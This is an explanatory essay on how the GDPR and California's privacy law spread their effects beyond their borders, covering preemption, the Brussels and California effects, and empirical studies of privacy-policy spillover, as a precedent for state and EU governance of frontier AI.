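# GDPR and California Privacy Law as a Precedent for Governing Frontier AI Without a US Federal Statute

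## The missing federal privacy statute and the two laws that stood in for it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a state privacy law designed rather differently, took effect on 1 January 2020. Many American companies follow one or both, because the laws cover some businesses based outside the EU or California and because Congress has never passed a general privacy law. In the autumn of 2026, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that specialists saw almost no chance of a bill passing that year. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, is similarly governed by rules from a few states and Europe, without a federal statute. How much the experience with privacy law applies to AI depends a good deal on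 what the privacy laws require, of whom, and where.

### What federal law covers and what it leaves out

Federal privacy law goes industry by industry. In the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the main statutes include these:

- The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health care providers, health plans and the firms that handle data for them. They may not disclose a patient's information to outsiders without consent, though there are exceptions, for instance for treatment and payment.
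- The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers banks and other financial institutions. They must notify customers and let them opt out before passing their nonpublic information to outside companies.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers credit bureaus, which must take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate and may release them only for permitted purposes, such as a lending decision.
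- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that target children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. These services need a parent's consent.

There are narrower statutes for telephone and cable companies, video rental (streaming included) and student records.

Each of these attaches to a kind of company or a kind of record, and the coverage stops where the definition stops. A hospital that records a patient's heart rate is under HIPAA. A company that sells a fitness watch and records the same heart rate generally is not, unless it is working for a hospital or an insurer. Data brokers, the companies that compile and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, fall under no sectoral privacy statute at all except where they count as credit bureaus. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule in 2024 on when they do count,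 and withdrew it in May 2025.)

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap by enforcing a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Congressional Research Service's 2019 overview, *Data Protection Law*, describes how the agency has developed privacy norms from that ban over the years. The FTC can most easily act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, since a broken promise is deceptive, but a company that promised very little is harder to act against.

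Contracts govern most of what remains. A user accepts a company's terms of service and privacy policy, which determine what the company may do with the data. No federal statute gives people a general right to see their data, correct it, delete it or stop its sale. State tort law adds little, because the privacy torts centre on the public disclosure of private facts, while modern disputes are more often about how companies collect and use data that never becomes public. The Constitution adds no protection here because it restrains governments, not private firms.

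### The GDPR's duties and fines

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 to update a 1995 directive, according to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation*. The law governs the processing of personal data in any industry. Brookings' *Highlights*, a summary of a panel held shortly before California's law took effect, stresses that the GDPR also covers small businesses and non-profits.

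*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold et al., 2022) describes what the GDPR requires of an ordinary website. The site needs a lawful ground for processing personal data, which for tracking tools such as cookies is usually the user's consent. It may collect only the data it needs for a legitimate purpose (data minimisation), and it must tell users when it passes their data to other companies. It also cannot avoid responsibility by outsourcing. If an advertising or analytics provider mishandles the data, the site may be jointly responsible, and users can sue it. This applies even to a small shop that installs a free analytics tool.

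The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and to take a copy elsewhere. Independent supervisory authorities in the member states enforce the law, rather than one European agency.

The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in sales could in principle be fined €4 billion. Because the turnover is worldwide, revenue earned in the United States can raise the maximum fine for a violation in Europe. Before the GDPR, Peukert and colleagues note, each member state set its own maximum, between €12,000 and €600,000, which was negligible for a large American company.

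### Where the GDPR applies

Under the 1995 directive, a foreign company came under EU privacy law only if it used equipment located in the EU. Article 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), to give the GDPR its formal title, goes much further. It covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing itself happens. It also covers companies with no EU establishment when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Peukert and colleagues sort the possibilities by the location of the website and the location of its user, which gives four cases:

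| Firm | User | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes, because of where the firm is |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes, if the firm targets people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No |

Citizenship doesn't affect whether someone is a user in the EU, so an American on holiday in Rome is one and a German living in Chicago is not.

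The table helps in judging claims that the GDPR changed how companies treat Americans, because the law itself requires some of those changes. If a French retailer tracks a shopper in Denver less than it used to, she is better off, but the retailer is only obeying the GDPR, which covers its customers everywhere. The same is true of an American retailer that becomes more careful with its customers in Berlin. Spillover is a change in how a firm treats people the law does not protect. With the GDPR, it can occur only in the bottom row, where a firm outside the EU deals with users outside the EU and has no direct legal duty to change its practices.

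A single company can fall into two rows at once because the GDPR's territorial test applies to each processing activity, not to the company as a whole. HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra territoriality* (2019) highlights this point in the Article 3 guidelines that the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, adopted that year. An American streaming service that markets itself in Spain owes GDPR duties to its Spanish subscribers but not to its subscribers in Boston, and the law allows it to run two sets of practices.

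The line between the last two rows is blurry. Whether a firm "targets" people in the EU depends on factors such as its site's language, the currency it accepts and its marketing, and regulators decide case by case. Peukert and colleagues point out that such questions can take years to settle, so in 2018 many foreign firms did not know whether they were covered. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an outside observer can't distinguish a firm that changed its site for everyone because it feared it might be covered from one that knew it was exempt and changed anyway.

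### California's law

California enacted the CCPA in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect. It was the first statute in the United States, state or federal, to protect privacy across all industries. In *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) treat the CCPA as a distinct regime that Californians deliberately designed to differ from Europe's. They find it stricter than the GDPR on some points and looser on others, and they reject journalists' description of it as a light version of the GDPR.

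The easiest difference to see is the default. Under the GDPR a company needs a ground such as consent before it processes anyone's data. Under the CCPA a company may generally collect an adult's data and sell it until that adult objects. (For children under 16 the rule flips, and the business needs consent before a sale.)

The CCPA also covers fewer organisations. It applies to for-profit businesses that do business in California and meet at least one of three tests, for which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the current figures:

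- gross revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of annual revenue from selling or sharing such information.

The CCPA's revenue threshold was $25 million until January 2025, and the California Attorney General's guide *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, last updated in August 2026, still lists that figure. The California Privacy Protection Agency adjusts the law's dollar amounts for inflation every two years, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), so the next change is due in January 2027.

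Only California residents have rights under the CCPA, though they keep them while travelling. This makes its reach simpler than the GDPR's. A French company owes GDPR duties to a customer in Denver, but a San Francisco company owes that customer no duties under the CCPA. Spillover from the CCPA is therefore any change in how a business, wherever it is based, treats people who live outside California.

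Residents can ask a business what information it has collected about them, where it came from and who received it. They can have the information deleted, with a fairly long list of exceptions, and they can tell the business to stop selling it or sharing it for advertising that tracks them across websites. A business has 45 days to answer a request to know or delete, which it can extend once by another 45, and 15 business days to act on an opt-out. It may not treat people worse for using these rights. People can also opt out without contacting each company separately, by using a browser that sends a standard signal. The best known is the Global Privacy Control, and covered businesses must treat such a signal as a valid request. Because the signal is automatic and visible, outsiders can fairly easily check whether a website complies.

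In November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA). The CPRA amended the CCPA, so "CCPA" now usually means the amended version. From January 2023 it gave residents the right to correct inaccurate information and to limit what businesses do with sensitive information, such as health data, precise location and the contents of messages. It also set up the California Privacy Protection Agency, a regulator whose main job is privacy.

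The agency shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General, who sues in court while the agency brings administrative cases. Since January 2025 the maximum penalty has been $2,663 per violation, with a higher cap for some kinds. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so the total can grow with the number of people affected. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, in which unencrypted information was stolen because a business failed to take reasonable care. They can then claim up to $799 per incident without proving a loss. For everything else they can only complain to the state, which may not act. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how many cases the two offices can bring.

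The agency can also write new rules, a power that few other state privacy laws grant. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), its rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, with later deadlines for the heavier duties. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must certify their first cybersecurity audits by April 2028. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending, must tell them so, explain on request how the technology affected them and, in some cases, let them opt out.

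### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress could override much of this. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal statute can preempt expressly, with a clause that describes the state laws it displaces. It can also preempt by implication, when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules cover the whole field. Federal agencies' regulations can preempt state law too, if a statute authorises them. But preemption requires a federal law, so the states' general privacy laws stand as long as Congress passes no general privacy statute. By August 2025, at least nineteen states had a general privacy law.

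When Congress does legislate, it can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. GLBA, the banking statute, set a floor for financial privacy. It requires only that customers get a chance to opt out before a bank shares their information with outside companies. It overrides inconsistent state laws, but a state law does not count as inconsistent if a federal regulator determines that it gives greater protection. This allowed California and Vermont to require an opt-in, under which a bank needs the customer's agreement before sharing. Few people change a default, so an opt-out rule leads to much more sharing than an opt-in rule.

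Most federal privacy statutes set minimum standards that states can exceed. FCRA, the credit reporting statute, limits the states more, because in 1996 Congress added a clause meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The clause bars state requirements "with respect to" certain subjects, but federal appeals courts have read those words narrowly. Nevada, for instance, makes debt collectors notify people and wait 60 days before reporting a medical debt to a credit bureau. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the law, reasoning that FCRA regulates the accuracy of what collectors report, not when they report it.

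Federal privacy bills also keep running into trouble over whether to set a floor or a ceiling. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection opposed the SECURE Data Act, a House bill, because it would impose a ceiling that stops the state from passing stronger protections as new technologies arrive.

Frontier AI now has its own state and European laws but no federal one. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers' safety duties, and the EU AI Act of 2024 includes duties for providers of general-purpose models. Will these laws change what developers do in places where the laws don't apply? Will they survive, given that Congress could preempt the state laws and the EU could soften its own? The answers may well differ, since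 a law can spread widely and later be weakened or overridden at home, or last for decades without changing anything beyond its borders.

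## Theory: when one jurisdiction's rule changes conduct elsewhere

A company that sells in both a strict jurisdiction and a lax one can leave the strict market, run two versions of its product, or follow the strict rule everywhere. If many companies follow it everywhere, the strict jurisdiction sets terms for people who had no vote on its laws. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this process its usual name, which refers to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies change what they do abroad although no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. The older term "California effect" describes the same process starting from a strict US state.

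### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, explains why some EU rules change conduct abroad and others don't. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her argument, sets out five conditions, all of which she considers necessary. Four determine whether a foreign company obeys the rule in its dealings with Europeans. Only the fifth, non-divisibility, affects whether the company treats everyone else the same way.

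Market size matters because a company can always leave a market instead of following its rules. It stays if access is worth more than the cost of adapting, which depends on how much it sells there compared with elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so the EU's rules on recyclable car parts barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese makers with large European sales adapted. In privacy, Google can hardly give up Europe, but a local newspaper in Ohio with forty readers in Germany can block them to avoid having to comply with the GDPR.

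Regulatory capacity means having officials who know the industry and can penalise companies that disobey. The GDPR, for example, allows fines based on a company's turnover. It also lets non-profit groups file complaints on people's behalf, which helps regulators detect violations. Schwartz (2019) recounts in *Global Data Privacy* that privacy groups used this power against Amazon, Facebook and Google as soon as the GDPR took effect.

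The standards must also be stringent, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too. The GDPR, for example, requires a legal ground for processing personal data, and American federal law has no general equivalent. Sometimes, though, each of two laws is stricter on a different point. European law requires consent before tracking, and California requires companies to obey browser opt-out signals, so a company that wanted one policy for both places would have to do both. Bradford allows for this case, in which a company can end up with a stricter policy than any single regulator demanded.

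Bradford calls a target inelastic when it can't move away from the rule. Traders could move to New York if the EU taxed financial trades heavily, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The GDPR protects people in the EU, so an American company that moves its servers from Dublin to Dallas still owes the same duties to its Irish users. The 1995 directive was easier to escape because it used an equipment test, and companies can move equipment.

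Non-divisibility means that a company can't easily apply a rule in one place and not in another. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, Bradford (2021) says that this condition explains the most in her theory. Non-divisibility can be legal, economic or technical. Mergers are legally non-divisible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies couldn't merge anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared the deal. Chemicals are often non-divisible for economic reasons, because one production line is cheaper than two, and Dow Chemical announced that it would meet the EU's chemicals rules in all its production. Bradford uses privacy as an example of technical non-divisibility. She argued in 2014 that Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in the EU and so had to adjust its worldwide operations. By 2021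 she cited the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design", which pushes companies to build protections into a product from the start, and so perhaps into every copy of it.

Privacy fits this condition less well than it fits the other four. A website can usually tell roughly where a visitor is, a shop knows where it is sending a parcel, and a product's default settings can differ by country. Bradford conceded in 2014 that new technology might let companies separate what they then could not. Her examples of things that divide easily included DVDs with regional codes, working hours and cars. Cars are an odd example for a theory descended from the California effect, but she wrote that carmakers were meeting different emission standards with different technologies.

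### What Vogel's account was about

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, in an account of lobbying. In the version most people know, which Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu tell in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, California tightens its limits on exhaust fumes, and General Motors builds every American car to the Californian standard because one design is cheaper than two. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) points out that Vogel did not claim that carmakers redesigned the cars they sold in states without similar rules.

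*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how strict rules in a rich market can spread to other countries. Exporters must adapt their products to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they gain if their home government adopts similar rules, because they can make more uniform products and domestic rivals who never exported will have to adapt too. Environmental groups want the same law for other reasons, so they and the exporters form an unlikely but effective alliance.

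German carmakers in the 1980s fit this well. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe how Germany pressed the European Community for tighter emission limits. Public alarm about acid rain started the push, but German firms already built cars for the strict American market, and tighter limits would hurt some of their European competitors more than them. In a statistical test, Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This pattern is consistent with exporters lobbying at home, though the data do not show that they did.

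The difference from the popular version is large in practice, because people in a lax state benefit from products redesigned for everyone whatever their legislature does, but benefit from companies' lobbying only once the legislature acts.

### Cost-based California effects

Frankenreiter, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the popular version its own name. A cost-based California effect occurs when the cost of treating people in different jurisdictions differently leads a company to meet the strictest standard everywhere. The definition has three elements:

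- the company does business under the laws of more than one jurisdiction;
- some of those jurisdictions set stricter standards than others;
- differentiation costs make it rational for the company to apply one standard to all its transactions.

This is narrower than Bradford's de facto Brussels effect, which includes companies that apply a rule globally to protect their brand. Frankenreiter excludes those cases because the consequences differ. For example, a law might require a manufacturer to make its widgets from steel, while customers in a neighboring jurisdiction prefer cheap plastic ones. If running two production lines costs too much, those customers get steel widgets at a higher price and are worse off. If they like steel and will pay for it, nobody has forced anything on them. An observer who sees only steel widgets in both jurisdictions cannot tell which happened.

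In plain terms, the company applies the strict rule everywhere when:

**differentiation cost > cost of extending the rule − gains from extending it**

The right-hand side is the net cost of extending the rule to people it does not protect. It includes compliance work and lost revenue, and for privacy rules the lost revenue can easily be larger.

A hypothetical social network has 200 million users outside the EU. A European limit on tracking costs it $2 in advertising revenue per user per year wherever it applies the limit, and running a separate European system costs $50 million a year. Extending the limit to users outside the EU would cost $400 million a year and save $50 million, so the company runs two systems and is $350 million a year better off.

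If the loss per user falls from $2 to 20 cents and nothing else changes, extending the limit costs $40 million and saves $50 million, so the company protects everyone. Above 25 cents per user, extending the limit would cost more than it saves.

A company can make this comparison separately for each duty in a law. Few people ask to download their data, so a download button may cost very little per user, while asking for consent before tracking can cost a great deal. The company would probably offer the button worldwide but ask for consent only in Europe. Judging the GDPR's reach outside Europe by the button alone would therefore overstate it, and judging by the consent request alone would understate it.

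On one side of the inequality, only the additional cost of extending a rule counts. A company that has already built software to delete Europeans' data has spent that money whether or not it lets Americans use the software. On the other side, the cost of differentiation includes the risk of putting people in the wrong group, so a firm that is unsure whether the GDPR covers some of its visitors may extend the rule partly as insurance. Frankenreiter notes that companies may find it easier to distinguish between countries than between US states. The CCPA adds to the difficulty because a visitor who connects from a hotel in Nevada may still have rights under it.

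Disclosure rules can instead give a company a reason to split its product by region, because information released in one place is available everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, consider what would happen if Google had to release its full search model. Website owners could study it to push their pages up the rankings, so Google might run a separate search algorithm for Europe to prevent them from using the published one to game results elsewhere.

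Company size also matters, because the cost of running two systems is often largely fixed, while the cost of extending a rule grows with the number of users. With 20 million users elsewhere instead of 200 million, the original loss of $2 each comes to $40 million, and the company protects everyone. Frankenreiter therefore expects that, other things equal, smaller firms are more likely to apply one rule everywhere, as are firms that earn more of their revenue in the strict market. The usual evidence for the effect is that Google and Facebook announced worldwide privacy changes in the spring of 2018. But they had an enormous number of users elsewhere and more engineers than almost anyone to build a second system, so if cost explains the effect, it is odd that they were among the first.

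### Other ways for a rule to travel

Reputation may better explain Facebook's conduct. The company made its announcement during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of data from millions of Facebook users. Frankenreiter suggests in his ProMarket summary that Facebook may have been trying to calm customers and regulators. Bradford says in her interview that some firms cannot risk letting customers elsewhere think they matter less than Europeans. If reputation is the cause, changes should cluster among famous companies, follow scandals, and concern things the public can see. A company that only wants to save the cost of a second system has no particular reason to publicize the change.

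Customer demand should vary by industry instead. People care more about privacy on a dating site than on a site that sells garden hoses, and Frankenreiter found that dating services were among those especially prone to extend GDPR-style policies. Demand also allows a company to sell a strict version and a lax one side by side, which a company trying to avoid two systems would not do. Frankenreiter offers a few reasons why a European law might matter even if American customers already wanted the protection. The law may help customers tell careful companies from careless ones, or make them aware of a problem they had ignored. Or, because the company has already paid the fixed costs for Europe, selling the better product elsewhere may have become profitable.

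Contracts can spread the GDPR's requirements to companies that have no European customers. Under the GDPR, a website can be responsible for what its analytics provider does, so European clients have reason to demand strict terms from American providers. A provider that changes its software for those clients may ship the same version to everyone. A bakery in Kansas that uses the software would then collect less data, even if its owners had never considered European law. Only through this channel would a firm's practices depend on its choice of supplier.

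EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Schwartz describes two successive agreements under which American companies could volunteer to follow EU standards to receive that data. These contractual commitments covered only data from Europe, so they gave Americans no protection unless a company chose to handle all its data the same way.

Compliance staff can have a slower influence. The GDPR requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, and someone has to list what data the company holds and check new products before launch. Checking only the European part of a product would be awkward. If the rule spreads through staff, internal procedures should change more than the rights a company advertises, and those procedures should spread as people change jobs, even to firms the law never covered. These changes are hard to see from outside.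 Schwartz notes that around the time the GDPR took effect, Microsoft's president and Apple's chief executive both called privacy a fundamental human right, as EU law does. That shows European ideas had reached the top of American companies, but an executive can adopt the phrase without changing how the company handles data.

Rules also spread when legislatures copy them, and Schwartz thinks that accounts based on EU market power underrate this. He cites the Australian scholar Graham Greenleaf, who counted 120 countries with European-style privacy laws by 2017. Schwartz stresses that the EU negotiated with countries such as Japan and accepted varied arrangements. He also argues that its model, a single law covering the public and private sectors, was easy to copy and that many people abroad found the ideas attractive. Bradford agrees that copying has several causes, including the precise drafting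 of EU rules and their availability in many languages. Unlike market pressure, a copied law binds purely local companies, which have no foreign rule to comply with and can't save money by merging separate compliance systems. Copying also requires a willing legislature, and in the United States, California's has been willing but Congress so far has not.

In Vogel's channel, lobbying for uniform law, support should come from companies that already comply, especially where their rivals do not. But a company that wants one rule may not want the strict one. Vogel and Kagan report the political scientist Miles Kahler's caveat that the savings from common standards must exceed the production costs that a strict rule adds at home. The invented social network that loses $2 per user would lose far more from a strict American law than it would save by closing its second system. It would do better to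 ask Congress for a weak federal law that overrides strict state ones. Dislike of a patchwork of laws can therefore lead some companies to spread a state's rule and others to try to get rid of it.

### When a government turns against the rule

Any of these channels can produce the same privacy policy on the same website. Which one did matters a good deal once a government tries to weaken the rule, though it may not matter much before then.

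If Congress overrode the CCPA, a company that gave Ohioans Californian rights only to avoid running two systems could save money by dropping those rights everywhere, unless the EU or another jurisdiction still required something similar. A cost-based effect therefore depends on the original rule surviving, though it is fairly safe from changes in public mood. A company that voluntarily protects Ohioans to please its customers can continue after the law has gone, but, as Frankenreiter observes, it can also reverse course more easily, because it would not have to pay for a second system.

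Supplier contracts can keep a repealed law's requirements in force until someone renegotiates them, and trained staff may follow the old procedures for a while, though their budget will be harder to defend. Laws copied by other jurisdictions are more durable: repealing the GDPR would not repeal Japan's privacy statute, and repealing the CCPA would leave other states' laws in force. A federal law that bars stricter state rules is a particular danger to state laws because it can override the original and all its copies in other states at once, though it could not override laws abroad.

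A government can also object to a foreign rule's effects on its own citizens. On 21 August 2025 the chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple, Alphabet, Meta and other technology companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, one on online safety and one on investigators' access to data. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy or security to comply with foreign law could violate American law. Reuters' *FTC Chair warns tech firms not to weaken data privacy* (2025) quotes his explanation that companies like to simplify compliance by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions", which is the cost-based California effect.

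Ferguson's legal argument would be hard to turn against the GDPR, which was not his target. The FTC's example of deception was a company that promises secure communications and then weakens them at a foreign government's request. A company that gives Americans more privacy than it promised has not deceived them in that way. But the economics are the same whatever the rule requires. As Frankenreiter notes, companies that extend privacy protections abroad to save money could extend censorship for the same reason.

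Such a threat raises the cost of extending a rule. In the 20-cent version of the example, the social network saves $50 million and loses $40 million by treating everyone alike, a net gain of $10 million. An expected penalty of just over $10 million a year from a hostile government would therefore make it split its systems. The company would still have its duties to Europeans, so only Americans would lose protection. If it could not split its product, it would have to give up one of the markets or risk punishment in one of them.

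## Before-and-after studies: what the GDPR changed for Americans

In the spring of 2018, companies with customers in the US and Europe had to decide whether to give Americans the protections the GDPR gave Europeans. Google and Facebook already used essentially the same privacy policy for both groups, and each company rewrote it for everyone on or shortly before 25 May. Amazon's American, British and German sites had much the same policy until 22 May, when Amazon changed the European versions but not the American one. Frankenreiter, who documented these cases, infers from the new European text that Amazon had stopped using email tracking in the EU.

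WhatsApp posted a new policy on its German site in late April, with a long explanation of users' GDPR rights, but did not change its American policy between August 2016 and January 2020. Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, therefore gave Americans the new European terms on another of its services but not on WhatsApp.

Pinterest showed everyone the same text, but listed the rights to see, correct, delete and move data under the words "If you're an EEA user, you can" (the EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In April 2018, Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data. In January 2019, it rewrote the sentence to offer deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

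Individual examples can support any theory about how the GDPR affected Americans, so systematic counts are useful. Frankenreiter and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, took this approach to the text of privacy policies. Peukert and colleagues studied what websites do by counting the outside companies that a site contacts when someone opens it.

### What companies promised Americans

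Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, weekly where he could, from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and had operators outside the EU. He collected the versions that American visitors saw. The other 336 were sites popular in Germany or the United Kingdom (then still in the EU) that had European operators or were aimed at Europeans.

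The GDPR led many American companies to rewrite their policies. In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American sites added almost 20% new text on average, far more than at any other point in the two years. Between April and July, 178 of the 357 sites added at least 10% new text, compared with 20 the winter before. Another 133 added none. Only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook, whose July versions were more than three-quarters new, so these often-cited companies were not typical.

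New text does not necessarily help Americans, as Pinterest's policy shows. The study therefore coded a sample of the policies by hand against nine items that the GDPR requires. Seven were rights, such as deletion, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. A policy could meet each requirement for everyone, only for Europeans, or not at all. The sample included 150 of the American sites, with each site's policy coded as it stood on 2 April and 1 October 2018.

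By October, 52 of the 150 sites (34.7%) met more than half of the items for European visitors, and 10 (6.7%) did so for Americans. Promises made to all visitors also counted for Europeans, so the 10 sites are among the 52. About one in five of the American sites that met more than half for Europeans therefore did the same for Americans. On average, the sites met 2.98 items for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

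The average for the 96 European sites in the hand-coded sample rose from 1.57 items in April to 6.13 in October. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that the nine items capture what the GDPR made companies write.

A cut-off at half of the items misses smaller improvements. Between April and October, 44 of the 150 American sites raised the protection they promised Americans, while 10 lowered it. Some spillover was therefore much more common than 6.7%, but it was mostly an extra right or two rather than the whole GDPR.

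American and European sites differ in many ways besides the law, so Frankenreiter compared the American and European privacy policies of the same 67 services, including Amazon and WhatsApp. In 33 of the 67 pairs, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy. The average gap was 13.7 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, law professors at New York University, report a seemingly opposite result: 75% of firms used the same privacy policy on their US-facing and EU-facing websites. They hand-coded policies from 177 firms, covering the periods before and after the GDPR took effect, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two professors. To identify spillover, they compared how fully the American and European policies met the GDPR's requirements. Compliance was imperfect in both.

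The project grew out of an earlier article on whether contract law could govern personal data. For that article, the two had studied firms' privacy policies and noticed GDPR-like terms appearing in those meant for Americans. Some firms now promised, for instance, to tell users about security breaches or to let them request a copy of their data.

### How 75% and 6.7% can both be right

The 75% is the share of firms that used one policy for both audiences. It does not measure how good those policies were, and a firm whose policy promised nothing to either audience would still count.

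Frankenreiter's own data contain a figure much nearer to 75%. In 58 of the 150 hand-coded policies, Europeans got more than Americans. In the other 92, or 61%, the two groups got the same. At most 10 of those 92 can have met more than half of the items for Americans, which leaves at least 82 policies, over half of the sample, that put the two groups on an equal footing and gave neither of them most of what the GDPR requires. Most of the apparent conflict disappears at this point. (The 61% is, if anything, too high as a measure of equal treatment. Amazon's American policy treated everyone alike, but Amazon had a different one for Europeans on its other sites.)

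All 58 unequal policies included rights that Americans could see but not use. A researcher would group Pinterest with Google when comparing whether firms show the same document in both places, but with Amazon when comparing what Americans can demand from them. Because 39% of American sites wrote their policies this way, the choice of comparison greatly affects the result.

Companies still write separate sections of their privacy policies for particular jurisdictions. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) documents this practice and suggests that readers may skip sections that seem meant for somebody else. This is untested, but if they do, Americans could miss information that applies to them as well as descriptions of rights that don't.

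The samples differ too. Every firm that Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied had a Europe-facing website. Frankenreiter started from sites that Americans visit, many of which do little business in the EU. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) reports that 53% of the 500 most visited sites in the United States also ranked in the top 500 of at least one EU country. The other 47% had less reason to worry about European law, and including such sites lowers the 6.7% figure.

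But this cannot be the whole explanation. The 52 sites that mostly complied for Europeans had evidently thought about European law, yet 42 of them did not give Americans most of the same protections.

The 67 matched pairs are the closest thing to a direct comparison, because each pair also involves one company with two audiences. About half of those companies changed their two policies to noticeably different degrees, while a quarter of firms in the New York sample had separate policies. But all 67 already ran a separate version of their site for Europeans, so Facebook, which served both continents from one address, would not qualify. Companies that have already built a second website are presumably more willing to write a second policy, so the matched pairs probably overstate how often companies split theirs.

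Industry could explain some of the remaining difference. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's 2019 article *Contracting for Personal Data*, on which their later work builds, compared firms by market, such as cloud computing, while Frankenreiter selected sites by traffic. His estimates imply that, among sites that had strengthened their policies for anyone, a dating site of a certain size had about an 81% chance of giving both groups the same rights, compared with about 24% for an online shop of the same size. With a gap that wide, including a few more dating sites or shops would change the headline number.

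The coded rights are a better guide than shared wording to what the GDPR gave Americans. Shared wording probably means that firms found it convenient to maintain one document, and it is weak evidence that they extended the law's substantive protections to people it doesn't cover.

However, counts of websites don't show how many people use each one. Frankenreiter notes that four of the five largest online services chose global compliance, at least on paper. Nearly every American who goes online uses one of them. Most Americans therefore probably gained some rights on the sites where they spend a lot of their time, even though the typical American site gave them few new ones.

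### Which firms extended the rights, and why

If differentiation costs were the reason for spillover, it should be more common among small sites and those with many European visitors. Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 American sites that had improved their policies for at least one group. The share of European visitors made no reliable difference. Contrary to the prediction about size, larger sites were more likely to offer both groups the same improved rights. An online shop with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of doing so, and one with 113 million had a 40% chance.

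The result on European visitors is weak evidence, since a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 70 sites. The result on size is harder to explain by cost. He tentatively offers two other explanations. People may worry more about their data when a powerful company holds it, so customers would value a promise from Google more than the same promise from a small shop. Or the largest companies, under growing scrutiny in Washington, may have hoped to persuade regulators that no new American law was necessary.

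Marotta-Wurgler and Davis conclude nearly the opposite and consider their results consistent with the cost explanation. Many firms kept a single policy, and Marotta-Wurgler says in the NYU Law interview that firms were more likely to extend the duties that were cheap to meet than the expensive ones.

Neither fact does much to distinguish cost from the other explanations. A company that wanted to please its customers or calm a regulator would also start with the cheapest duties. The theory is about the cost of running two sets of data practices, whereas the cost of a second policy is mostly lawyers' time. A firm could easily afford a second policy and still keep only one because nobody saw a reason to write another.

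The study's most interesting result is that the strongest predictor of spillover was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU, a factor earlier work had hardly discussed. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European employees tell their American colleagues that the GDPR is a big deal, and that in-house lawyers pass along expertise and norms. The finding is about the best evidence so far for this slow influence of compliance staff, although nobody in the study observed those conversations.

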